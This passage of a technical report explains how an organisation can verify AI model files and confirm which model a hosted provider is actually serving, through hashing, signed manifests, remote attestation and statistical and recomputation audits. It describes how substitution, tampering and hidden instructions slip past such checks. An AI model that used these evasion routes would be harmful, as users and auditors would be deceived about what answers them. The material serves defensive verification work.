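| On admission to production | The version in the deployment request, and the version Chitra approved | The approval record | The request fails and version 6 stays in service |
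| Just before loading | The files on the server, and the approved manifest | The approval record | The classifier does not start |
| Periodically in service | The files on the server, and the versions still approved | The approval record and the list of withdrawals | Operations staff get an alert, and Chitra decides what to do |

A comparison is weak if the person who could have changed the files also holds the reference hash. Ana is in that position at registration, so the first comparison is worth making. A hash recorded by the training job would reveal any change made to the weights before she signed them.

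When hashes don't match before deployment, software can refuse the files with little disruption. Once the model is in service, stopping it automatically is riskier, because anyone able to change one byte on the server could switch off fraud detection for the whole agency. An alert and a quick decision by Chitra may be better. Whoever responds should save the unexpected files before replacing them, because they may be the only evidence of what happened.

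### Checks on the production servers

Many organisations run models on Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs on a cluster of servers. Each program comes in a container image and runs in a unit called a pod. An admission controller can check each request for a new pod against the organisation's rules. According to Kubernetes (2023), the controller checks the image's signature before the cluster downloads the image, if a download is needed. The pod does not start if the check fails.

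This does not protect a model whose files are stored outside the image. According to the summary of the DevConf.CZ talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), organisations sign and verify container images but "almost never" do the same for AI models.

Mikhalev (2026) dealt with this in *AI-BOM at Admission* by packaging the model itself as an image. The test cluster accepts a model only if it comes from an internal registry, is referenced by digest, carries the operator's signature, and has a signed bill of materials listing its components and licences. The cluster refused one model with a valid signature from the trusted key because its bill of materials declared a licence the site did not allow. The benefits agency could use the same mechanism to enforce the conditions in Chitra's approval.

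Mikhalev's way of testing the rules is also worth copying. Every day, and after every change, the cluster receives requests for one valid pod and six with deliberate faults. Mikhalev checks that the cluster refuses each faulty pod because of the rule that pod breaks. Without this check, refusals caused by a typing error in the rules could look correct.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool that checks the files later, just before they are loaded. If a new pod has a particular label, the tool adds a small container that runs first and verifies the model's signature. If the signature does not match the files, the main program does not start. But someone can avoid the check by leaving out the label, so the agency would need an admission rule that rejects any model-serving pod without the label. Sigstore calls the tool an early proof of concept.

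Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview* describes a service that checks the container images of running pods at least every 24 hours and logs any that break the current rules. It can therefore find an image that was acceptable when the pod started but has since lost its approval. It also keeps logging pods that an engineer started through an emergency bypass, whereas the check at deployment logs the bypass only once. The service never stops a pod. It also doesn't cover model files stored outside the container image, so the agency would have to write its own daily job to hash version 7's three files.

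### The gap between checking a file and using it

A model file can be replaced after its hash is checked but before it is loaded whenever the checking program and the loading program read the file separately. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. For example, a server hashes version 7's weights at 09:00, and the result matches the recorded hash. Someone replaces the file at 09:01, and the classifier loads the replacement at 09:02. The log shows a successful check followed by a normal start.

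A program that hashes a file from beginning to end does not go back to the parts it has already read, so an intruder can alter the start of the file while the program works on the rest. The intruder would have only a moment to do this with version 7, but about 20 minutes with a 140 GB model on Kliukovkin's server.

At admission, someone could move an image's tag after the controller has checked it, so the request should identify the image by its digest.

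For a small model such as version 7, the best remedy is to read each file once. The program copies the file into memory, hashes that copy and loads the model from it. With a larger model, the agency can put the files in storage that only the deployment account can write to, then remove that account's write access before the check begins. Sigstore's tool doesn't set up this protection. Its extra container verifies the files and exits, and the main program then reads them from the same storage, which other programs may share. Giving the classifier read-only access would not help if another program could still write there.

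Once the classifier has started, it runs from memory and may not read its files again until the next restart, but the daily check examines only the files on disk. An intruder could load altered weights and then put the original file back, and every later check would pass. Hashing the weights on the graphics processor that runs them, as Sentry does, makes this harder. The daily check is more useful when someone has replaced a file but nobody has restarted the service, because the agency can restore the original before the change affects a claimant.

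### A threshold that moved

The choice of files to hash matters as much as the timing. Suppose the agency has a second classifier, also made of three files, which screens applications for housing support. Chitra approves it with a threshold of 0.70, at which it flags 400 of every 10,000 applications. An engineer then restores an old configuration file by mistake, which lowers the threshold to 0.60. The classifier now flags 650 of every 10,000 applications, although its weights are unchanged.

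| What the agency compares | Approved hash | Hash on the server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | 71d8…4c20 | 71d8…4c20 | Match |
| Preprocessing file | 88fb…02e6 | 88fb…02e6 | Match |
| Configuration file | 0e93…a7b5 | 5c16…d284 | Mismatch |
| Manifest of all three | b24a…913f | f70c…68d1 | Mismatch |

A comparison of the manifests catches the mistake, and a comparison of the weights alone does not.

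If the service reads its configuration only when it starts, a check just before loading stops the mistake before it affects anyone. If the service rereads the file while it runs, only the periodic check can catch the mistake before the next restart. With 10,000 applications a month, the wrong threshold flags about eight extra people a day. A daily check would limit the total to about eight, but if the agency checked only at restarts and the next one came three months later, the threshold would flag about 750.

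The agency should keep the approved files as well as their hashes. Otherwise, the engineer would know that the configuration file was wrong but would have no approved copy to restore.

### When the software around the files changes

All three files can match while the software that runs them changes. If version 7 depends on scikit-learn, a common machine learning library, an engineer could update it without touching any of the files. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a small Python tool that checks for changes to both the model file and the software. When someone saves a model, the tool writes a manifest with the file's SHA-256 hash, the Python version and the versions of the libraries that the model probably needs.

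Modelstamp first reads the manifest and authenticates it if the user has supplied a key. It then checks the file's size and hash and compares the software versions before loading the model. The order matters because loading some Python formats, such as pickle, can run code hidden in the file, so a check after loading would be too late.

A wrong hash stops the model from loading, but a changed library only produces a warning by default. This default makes sense for a researcher, since many updates are harmless, but the agency should choose the stricter setting, which refuses to load the model. Otherwise version 7 could run with a changed library for months without anyone reading the warning in the log.

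Dhekne tested the version check in 14 scenarios, each time saving a model in one software environment and checking it in another. Modelstamp reported every change that Dhekne had classed as relevant, including a small update of scikit-learn from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2. It ignored changes to six unrelated packages, and when Dhekne combined those with the scikit-learn update, it reported only scikit-learn. Another eight scenarios tested changes to the saved model or its manifest.

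| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Alter the model file | Rejected |
| Alter the hash in the manifest | Rejected |
| Replace a signed model and manifest with unsigned ones | Rejected |
| Replace both and sign with an untrusted key | Rejected |
| Replace a model and its unsigned manifest together | Accepted |
| Edit the model's description in an unsigned manifest | Accepted |
| Replace both and sign with the trusted key | Accepted |
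| Put back an older model with its valid manifest | Accepted |

Dhekne had predicted all eight results, including the four acceptances. The seventh result is the most worrying for the benefits agency. Modelstamp uses a shared key, so any server that can check a manifest can also sign one, and an intruder on that server could approve replacement weights. Signing with Chitra's private key would prevent this, because the server would need only her public key to check manifests. A list of withdrawn approvals would fix the eighth.

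The scenarios show that the tool behaves as designed, but they don't measure how many real faults it would catch. Dhekne acknowledges that the same project produced both the tool and the tests. The check of library versions may also be too narrow for version 7. For a scikit-learn model, Modelstamp compares the versions of scikit-learn and three supporting libraries. It treats pandas, a library for handling tables, as unrelated, and one of the 14 scenarios confirms that it ignores a pandas update. But if version 7's preprocessing file used pandas to read claim forms, an update that changed how pandas interpreted dates could change people's scores.

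Chitra's approval record already contains a hash of the whole serving software package, which would reveal a change to any library in it. But it would also raise an alarm over libraries that make no difference. The agency could use the package hash to block the deployment, then use a list of versions, like Modelstamp's, to find the cause.

Modelstamp adds little delay, verifying a 10 MiB file in 0.032 seconds and a 1 GiB file in 3.3 seconds. It reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, so the file could change between the two reads.

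### When the deployed files should differ

Some mismatches have innocent causes, such as an incomplete download. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to confirm that they have downloaded the large weights files before checking a signature, because the download tool can leave small placeholders in their place.

In other cases, the organisation changes the files on purpose between training and use.

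| Change | Effect on the model | What Ben should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | The same numbers in a different file layout | A comparison of every number, and a sample of scores |
| Compilation | Code for a particular processor, which may round differently | Scores for past claims, on the production hardware |
| Quantization | Fewer bits for each weight, so most weights change slightly | All performance tests, including flag rates for disabled claimants |
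| Fine-tuning | Further training, usually on new data | The whole review, including the new data |

Quantization is hard to avoid with large models. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Scout, a language model with 109 billion parameters that fits on a single GPU if each weight takes up 4 bits. The weights need about 218 GB at 16 bits each, but only about 55 GB at 4 bits. An organisation with one GPU will therefore probably run a file that doesn't match any file the developer tested at 16 bits.

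For version 7, small rounding differences matter mainly near the threshold. A claim that scored 0.8001 before compilation might score 0.7999 afterwards and no longer go to an investigator. Ben could score 10,000 past claims with both copies and check every claim that crossed 0.80. If there were three, he could read them all in a morning. If there were 50, in a month that normally produces 200 flags, he should treat the compiled copy as a different model.

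Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour without changing its original weights, because developers often train an adapter, a small file that works together with the original model. If an engineer loaded an approved language model with an unapproved adapter, a check on the original weights would still succeed, so the manifest has to include the adapter. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a coalition that develops signed records for photographs and video, recommends that an adapter's record name both its base model and the data used to train it.

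### A record from the old hash to the new one

If a hypothetical agency compiles version 7 of its model for faster servers, a signed record can link the approved files to the new ones.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Root hash 9c41…e07b, version 7 as approved |
| Operation | Compile the weights for the production processor |
| Tool | Compiler package with hash 64e2…b90d, and its settings |
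| Output | Root hash 27ad…c3f0 |
| Signed by | The agency's conversion service |

When the approval gate finds files with the hash 27ad…c3f0, which Chitra has never approved, it looks up this record and checks the signature. It can then follow the input hash back to her approval. In C2PA, a new model's record similarly lists the earlier model and any new training data as "ingredients". One of C2PA's sample records still specifies SHA-1, which an agency should replace with SHA-256.

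The record shows that the conversion service attests to the link between the two copies, but not that they behave alike. Whether Ben's old results still apply depends on how the model was changed. After a format conversion, software can compare every number in the two files, and if they all match, Ben needs to do little more. After quantization or fine-tuning, he needs new tests.

Chitra's approval of version 7 expires as soon as any listed file changes, so even an exact format conversion needs a new signature from her. This might take her five minutes if she has Ben's comparison. The agency could let her approve exact conversions in advance, provided that she specified the tool and that software compared every number after each conversion. She should not approve quantization in advance, because nobody knows how it will affect disabled claimants until Ben measures it.

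It is often simpler for Ana to compile version 7 before Ben starts his review, but she can't do that for servers the agency buys a year after the approval.

### Atlas and the full chain

One record covers one change. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, apply the idea to a model's whole life, from preparing the data to deployment. Each step works in the same way:

1. Atlas hashes every input and asks a verification service to compare the hashes with known good values in a log.
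2. The step runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine and can produce signed evidence of the software it has loaded.
3. Atlas hashes the outputs and signs a record of the inputs, the operation and the outputs.
4. The record includes the hash of each input's own record, so the records form a chain. Atlas stores them in a log that accepts new entries but no edits.

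A verifier first checks the signatures and hashes, then whether the right software ran, and finally the earlier records, as far back as its policy requires. For version 7, the chain would run from the past claims through Ana's training job to the compiled copy on the server. The known good values would be in a log that Ana did not control, as the agency's first comparison requires. But the agency would have to trust whoever ran the log, because Atlas assumes that the log service is honest and secure.

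Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype of Atlas and used it on two pipelines. One fine-tuned BERT, a language model, and covered the steps from the original model to deployment. The other fine-tuned a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, in versions based on two language models. They connected Atlas to Kubeflow, an existing pipeline tool, without changing the pipelines much.

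Training took less than 8 per cent longer in all tests, mainly because of producing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to the size of the model. Reusing results for unchanged files and running checks in parallel cut this time by up to half.

These measurements are preliminary, and Spoczynski and colleagues plan more extensive ones. They argue from the design that Atlas would detect tampering but report no staged attacks, so the case studies are better evidence that the system is practical than that it is secure. Hardware evidence from GPUs was also a weak point, and they left training across many machines for future work. Both limits matter for a large language model, but less for a fraud classifier, which can be trained on one ordinary processor.

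### Llama 4 Maverick and the wrong test result

Test results also need a hash to identify the model that was tested. On 5 April 2025, Meta released the language model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. But the score came from what Meta called an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download.

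Three days later, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. The drop in rank probably exaggerates the difference in quality, since The Decoder notes that the gaps between models' scores were often marginal.

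Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick for the top of the ranking, and that the released model had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit," as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

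Meta had disclosed that the tested version of Maverick was experimental, but nobody could tell from that word how much it differed from the release. If LMArena had published a hash of the tested files beside the score, anyone who downloaded the released model could have found the mismatch the same day. This assumes LMArena had the files. If it had only sent questions to Meta's servers, Meta would have had to supply the hash, and readers would have had to trust it.

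A hash would not have dealt with selective reporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in March, shortly before the release. When a developer publishes the best of 27 scores, that score is probably partly due to luck, even if the developer releases the exact variant that earned it.

The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under the policy dated 30 April 2026 in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that offers early access to a model must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it. The policy does not require a hash. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena treats the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes, which is a sensible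 safeguard but takes longer than comparing two hashes.

The benefits agency could make the same mistake without trying to impress voters. Ana may have measured her 85 per cent on an experimental copy with slightly different preprocessing, and then registered another copy. Chitra's approval record contains a hash of Ana's report, which can reveal changes to the report's text but does not identify the model Ana tested. The report should state the root hash of the tested files, and Ben should compare it with the registered version's root hash before reading further.

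### What a matching hash cannot show

A match cannot reveal damage that happened before anyone recorded the reference hash. For example, a dishonest official might have spent years marking fraudulent claims from one landlord's tenants as honest. Version 7 would learn from those records to give similar claims low scores, and its files would still match at all six points. Hashing the past claims would not help, because the false entries would already be in them when they were hashed. If an auditor later discovered the entries, however, they could use a chain of records to find which versions had been trained on them.

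The same applies to a fault that Ben misses or one that Chitra knowingly accepts. Hash checks can also delay a repair, because the gate blocks the corrected files until someone approves them.

A match also covers only what is in the manifest. A language model's prompt is often stored in a database or in the application's code, where someone can change it without altering any file that the agency hashes. The unauthorised change to Grok was of this kind. Serving software can also affect a model's output while the hashes still match. According to The Decoder, Meta's head of generative AI blamed the uneven quality that users reported after the Llama 4 release on services that were still adjusting their software to the new models.

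An agency that used a language model could add a fixed prompt to the manifest like any other file. It could not hash in advance the text that an application adds for each request, such as the date or a retrieved document. Ben would instead have to review the template and the rules for choosing documents, and the agency would have to hash the code that applies them.

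## Checking which model is answering requests

A server whose files all match the approved hashes may still return answers from another model, for example by passing some requests to a second machine. A claimant's lawyer, a regulator or an internal reviewer often sees only the answers, which don't identify the files that produced them.

The problem is worst when an organisation rents a model. Suppose the invented benefits agency also wants summaries of the letters that claimants send. It picks a large language model with published weights, Ben tests a copy, and Chitra approves the model. An outside company then runs it. The agency's software sends letters to the company and receives summaries, but neither Ben nor Chitra can inspect the company's disks.

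### Why a provider might use a different model

Providers that swap models usually do so to save money. Cai, Shi and colleagues explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that a provider can bill for a large model and answer with a smaller one, or with a quantized copy of the right one. It might also reroute requests when its servers are busy. Even if the rerouting may be well meant, the agency still gets summaries from a model that Ben never tested.

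Companies that offer the same model can get different results from it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that served the language model Kimi K2. Some reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference version on rough measures of how the model used tools.

Ben can't rely on asking the model what it is. Cai and colleagues put such questions to several models 500 times each. The answers identified at most the model family and developer. Answers about size or quantization were correct less than 5 per cent of the time. A provider can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to give another name.

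Better checks need more help from the provider. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many methods assume privileged access, while outside auditors typically see a fixed interface and have no control over prompts, sampling or internal logs.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation needs the most help from the provider. A trusted execution environment, which Atlas also uses, produces signed evidence of the software a machine has loaded. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside such environments, released a draft open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Under WCM, this evidence determines whether a machine may decrypt a model.

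The model's builder first encrypts the weights. The builder and a custodian, who runs the service that holds the decryption key, then sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the serving software they approve. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange that follows, which works roughly like this:

1. As the protected environment starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. Engineers call the result a measurement.
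2. The machine asks the key service for a challenge, a value that works only once. This prevents anyone from reusing evidence from an earlier start.
3. The processor signs a statement that contains the measurement, the challenge and a temporary public key. If the policy requires it, the GPU supplies evidence too.
4. The key service checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that nobody has revoked the certificates, and that the measurement is on the approved list.
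5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key so that only this environment can open it. The environment can then decrypt the weights and start to answer requests.

OPAQUE designed WCM for AI companies whose models run on customers' machines. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Pogorelec that "WCM protects the model from the customer." But the benefits agency could use the same mechanism for version 7. Chitra would approve the measurement of the serving software along with the three files. Comparing the three files would not reveal a later edit to the serving software, but the edit would change the measurement at the next start, and the weights would stay encrypted.

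WCM also requires the environment to renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the environment must stop serving and erase the key.

The public demonstration of WCM tested much less than this. It used a placeholder instead of a real key, and synthetic evidence generated by ordinary software without secure hardware. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique reports that the demonstration released the placeholder for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. This shows that the decision logic works in two simple cases. The standard's 91 automated checks also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, but people who try the public demonstration can't confirm that.

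#### What the agency would have to trust

Cai and colleagues write that attestation shifts trust from the provider's honesty to the hardware manufacturer's integrity. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip can sign false evidence that looks genuine. Pogorelec notes that physical attacks on these chips have been documented. Such attacks are a particular concern with a rented model, because the company that might want to cheat has the chips in its own building.

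The agency would also have to trust the software being measured. Like any hash, a measurement doesn't show that a program is safe. In Siddique's example, an approved application has a function for exporting the weights, and attestation doesn't remove it. Someone independent therefore has to read the code before Chitra approves its measurement. The key service also needs its own record of which manifest to accept, just as the approval gate needs a list of accepted signers.

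Releasing the key shows that an approved environment could open the approved weights, but the provider could keep one machine with that environment for inspections and send most letters to a cheaper model. The agency could prevent this by connecting its software directly to the attested environment over an encrypted link whose key appears in the signed evidence.

Alternatively, the environment could sign each answer. Sharif proposes this in an Internet-Draft, a working document for internet standards. Each signing key would belong to a particular instance of a model, so a claimant's lawyer could check a year later which instance had produced a summary. But the signature wouldn't prove which model had answered if the provider could use the same key to sign another model's answers.

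Speed does not seem to be a serious obstacle. Cai and colleagues ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on one GPU, with and without the protected environment. With 64 simultaneous requests, the environment reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or about 3 per cent. With a single request, the loss was about 15 per cent. It is harder to persuade providers to buy suitable hardware and offer the evidence.

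### Comparing many answers at once

Without attestation, Ben can compare the provider's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. He would learn little from comparing one answer from each, because language models generate text partly at random and the same model may summarise a letter in two different ways. He needs many answers from both sources and a measure of how much the two collections differ.

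One such measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD²(P,Q) = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)]

Here P is the distribution of answers from the trusted copy, and x and x′ are two answers drawn from it. Q is the distribution of the provider's answers, and y and y′ are two answers drawn from that. The function k scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt, and E means the average over many pairs. If the two distributions are the same, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, so the result is zero.

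A simple choice for k is the number of positions at which two texts have the same character. Suppose that, on average, two answers from the trusted copy match at 90 positions, two from the provider at 100, and one from each at 85. The squared discrepancy is 90 + 100 − 2 × 85 = 20.

A small positive result could be luck. To check, Ben can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the discrepancy. If he does this 1,000 times and only 10 splits give a result of 20 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation. He would normally choose a cut-off in advance, such as 5 per cent, and accept that one honest provider in 20 will fail the test.

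Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) simulated this in *Model Equality Testing*, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. The test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, so it typically detected a changed model about three times in four. The changes included quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text.

They then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies, all offering one of four Llama models from Meta, in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar and used 20 or 25 prompts, again with an average of 10 answers to each, and a stricter cut-off of 1 per cent. Eleven of the 31 services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

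At that cut-off, chance alone would explain fewer than one of the 11 failures. But a failure does not show that a company used a different model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, a model from another company. The answers from Perplexity's version also varied less than those from Meta's weights, but a different sampling setting could have caused this. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that would change the answers.

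Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all its services passed. Gao and colleagues declare this interest in the paper and say that no provider saw the results before publication. They also released their code and data, so other researchers can repeat the test.

The same method can help with models whose weights are secret. Ben could save 250 answers on the day Chitra approves a model, send the same prompts a month later and test whether the answers have changed. This could reveal that the provider had changed the model since Chitra approved it, but it would not tell Ben which model she had approved. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in the letters that claimants send would not cause a false alarm.

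### Mixed answers and honest differences

A provider can make this test much weaker by substituting only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from an 8-bit quantized copy. When the copy supplied 20 per cent of the answers, the test detected the substitution only about 5 per cent of the time, which is how often it wrongly flags an honest provider. For smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20 per cent of the time even when every answer came from the quantized copy. Gao and colleagues had found that the test worked well against 8-bit copies, so how well it works probably depends heavily on the model and set-up.

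Other checks on the text have similar weaknesses. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized copy, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Standard exams don't help much either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8 per cent. A provider could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model, so Ben should use prompts that look like ordinary letters.

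An audit can also flag an honest provider by mistake. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose their own sampling settings, default instructions and serving software, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares a provider with a single reference set-up may mistake any of these choices for a substituted model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests 16 models and tries to estimate the share of substituted answers, but its main detection test counts a false alarm only when it rejects the right model under the reference settings. The resulting rate doesn't show how often an honest provider with other settings would fail.

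*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measures the effect of changing several settings. Each change applied to every answer, and the audit estimated the share of answers that came from a substitute model.

| What changed | Estimated share substituted | How often the audit raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature, which controls randomness | 4% | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 11% | 30% |
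| Temperature of zero | 30% | 60% |
| Reasoning effort, between minimum and high | 14% | 61% |
| Different model | 53% | 78% |

The paper concludes that its audit can distinguish a new model from an honest change of temperature, and that is fair for small changes. But a change in reasoning effort raised an alarm almost as often as a different model did. When all of the answers were substituted, the audit estimated that only 53 per cent were. An alarm is therefore a reason for Ben to question the provider, not proof of cheating.

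*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test from Gao and colleagues to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official ones on two sets of questions. The paper warns that passing the test would not have certified a service as faithful, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

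### Recomputing individual answers

If Ben has the approved weights, he can check a particular answer by calculating it again. This is easy for version 7, which should give the same claim the same score every time. Each morning he could pick 100 of the previous day's claims at random, score them with the approved files on a separate computer and compare the results. This would catch replaced weights and a lowered threshold. It would also catch software that raised every score from one district, if the sample included claims from there.

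Language models are harder to check because their calculations are slightly unpredictable. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. On a GPU, the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and then everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most likely next token.

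Hashing the answers would therefore produce constant false alarms, so a useful check has to tolerate rounding without tolerating a different model. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, do this with the numbers inside the model:

1. While the model writes, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last internal layer, once every 32 tokens. Large values suffer least from rounding.
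2. The provider packs them into a fingerprint of 258 bytes and sends it with the answer.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. This is much faster than writing the answer, because the copy can process all the tokens at once.
4. The verifier compares the two sets of values. If more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size, the answer fails. It also fails if the remaining digits differ too much.

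The results left a wide gap between honest and altered answers.

| Situation | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different hardware or software | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

In these tests, TOPLOC accepted every honest answer and rejected every altered one. But Ong and colleagues set the limits after studying the same error figures, so this result is weaker evidence than a perfect score on fresh data would be. They also acknowledge that the margin is small for 8-bit copies and that slight changes to a prompt or the weights are harder to detect.

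A dishonest provider could also use a small model to write the answer, then run the approved model over the text to produce a valid fingerprint. TOPLOC would accept the fingerprint because it records only the approved model's calculations on that text.

#### Fixing the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues address this weakness with a method called Token-DiFR. A starting value, the seed, determines the random numbers a language model uses to choose tokens. If the verifier knows the seed and the sampling rule, it can predict nearly every token. In their tests, over 98 per cent of tokens matched. Where a token differs, the method measures how much higher the trusted copy scored its own choice, then averages these differences over many tokens. Text from a small model would produce too many large differences.

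Token-DiFR almost perfectly separated 4-bit copies from honest ones after 300 tokens, roughly a page of text. It took a few thousand tokens to reliably detect a smaller change, compressing only the model's working memory to 8 bits. When honest answers came from several kinds of GPU, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one model, even after 10,000 tokens. A few thousand tokens were enough if the verifier and provider used the same hardware and software.

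Few providers can be checked this way in ordinary use, because the verifier needs the weights, the seed and the sampling rule. At temperature zero the model makes no random choices, so the verifier doesn't need the seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to audit five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit original, and SiliconFlow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference in their answers. A dishonest provider could evade this kind of audit by using the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

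Random checks reduce the work of verification. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with answers from computers its organisers did not control. The project used TOPLOC to verify the answers, rewarding valid batches and penalising invalid ones. Verification was up to 100 times as fast as generation. Providers did not know which batches the verifier would choose, so it could save more time by checking only some of them. If a provider substitutes 5 per cent of its answers and Ben checks 100 at random, the chance that he picks at least one substitute is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. He would still need a check that reliably recognises a substitute, but with one he would be much more likely to detect substitution than with a statistical test that fails when 20 per cent of the answers are substitutes.

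In principle, a provider could instead prove mathematically that it ran the right calculation. Ong and colleagues estimate that for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, one such method would need about 23 days to produce the proof and another 18 days to check it.

### Choosing a method

Some providers also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues call these the strongest software check they tried, because even quantizing the model changes them. But the auditor needs the weights for comparison, and four of the 11 providers the team surveyed in March 2025 returned no log probabilities.

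| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Special hardware and the provider's cooperation | About 3% of output on a busy server | Unapproved software or weights on the attested machine | Requests that go elsewhere; faults in approved software |
| MMD test | Answers from the provider and a reference | Less than $1 per audit in 2024 | A different model, and some quantized copies | A small share of substituted answers |
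| Log probabilities | Weights, and log probabilities from the provider | One calculation per answer checked | Quantization and minor version changes | Substitution outside the answers checked |
| TOPLOC | Weights, and fingerprints from the provider | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and one fast calculation per check | A different model or a hidden instruction | Text from a small model with a valid fingerprint |
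| Token-DiFR | Weights, seed and sampling rule | One fast calculation per check | Quantization and sampling faults | Very small changes on mixed hardware |

For the letter summaries, the agency's best protection is probably a contract that specifies the exact weights and precision, fixes the sampling settings and lets Ben recompute a random sample of real answers. He could do none of this with a closed model unless its developer cooperated. A regulator who sees only a closed model's answers can test whether the answers have changed, but is unlikely to be able to prove which model produced them.

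If a wrong answer could cause someone to lose their benefits, it may be simpler for the agency to run the model itself. That removes the provider's motive to cheat, but the agency's own staff could still make a mistake.

### When the right model gives bad answers

Answers can get worse even if nobody replaces the model. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded answers from its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problems to these faults alone and says the company never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

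| Fault | When it began | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent short requests to servers configured for very long texts | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
| A configuration error made unlikely tokens look likely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
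| New code exposed a compiler fault that sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

A check on the weights would presumably have passed throughout. Attestation would have revealed new software on the servers, but Anthropic had installed that software on purpose and would presumably have approved its measurement.

The company's own evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The routing fault was especially hard to detect from outside because once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, that user's later requests were likely to go there too. A regulator testing from one account might have seen nothing wrong while another customer repeatedly received bad answers.

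Anthropic's customers could not have recomputed the answers, because the company does not publish Claude's weights, but Anthropic itself could have. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works there, tested Token-DiFR on a similar fault. For 1 per cent of tokens, their sampler picked at random from the few most likely tokens, regardless of their relative probabilities. The method detected this fairly quickly in one model. In another, the standard score missed one version of the fault, and detecting it took 10,000 tokens and a score that emphasised rare, large differences.

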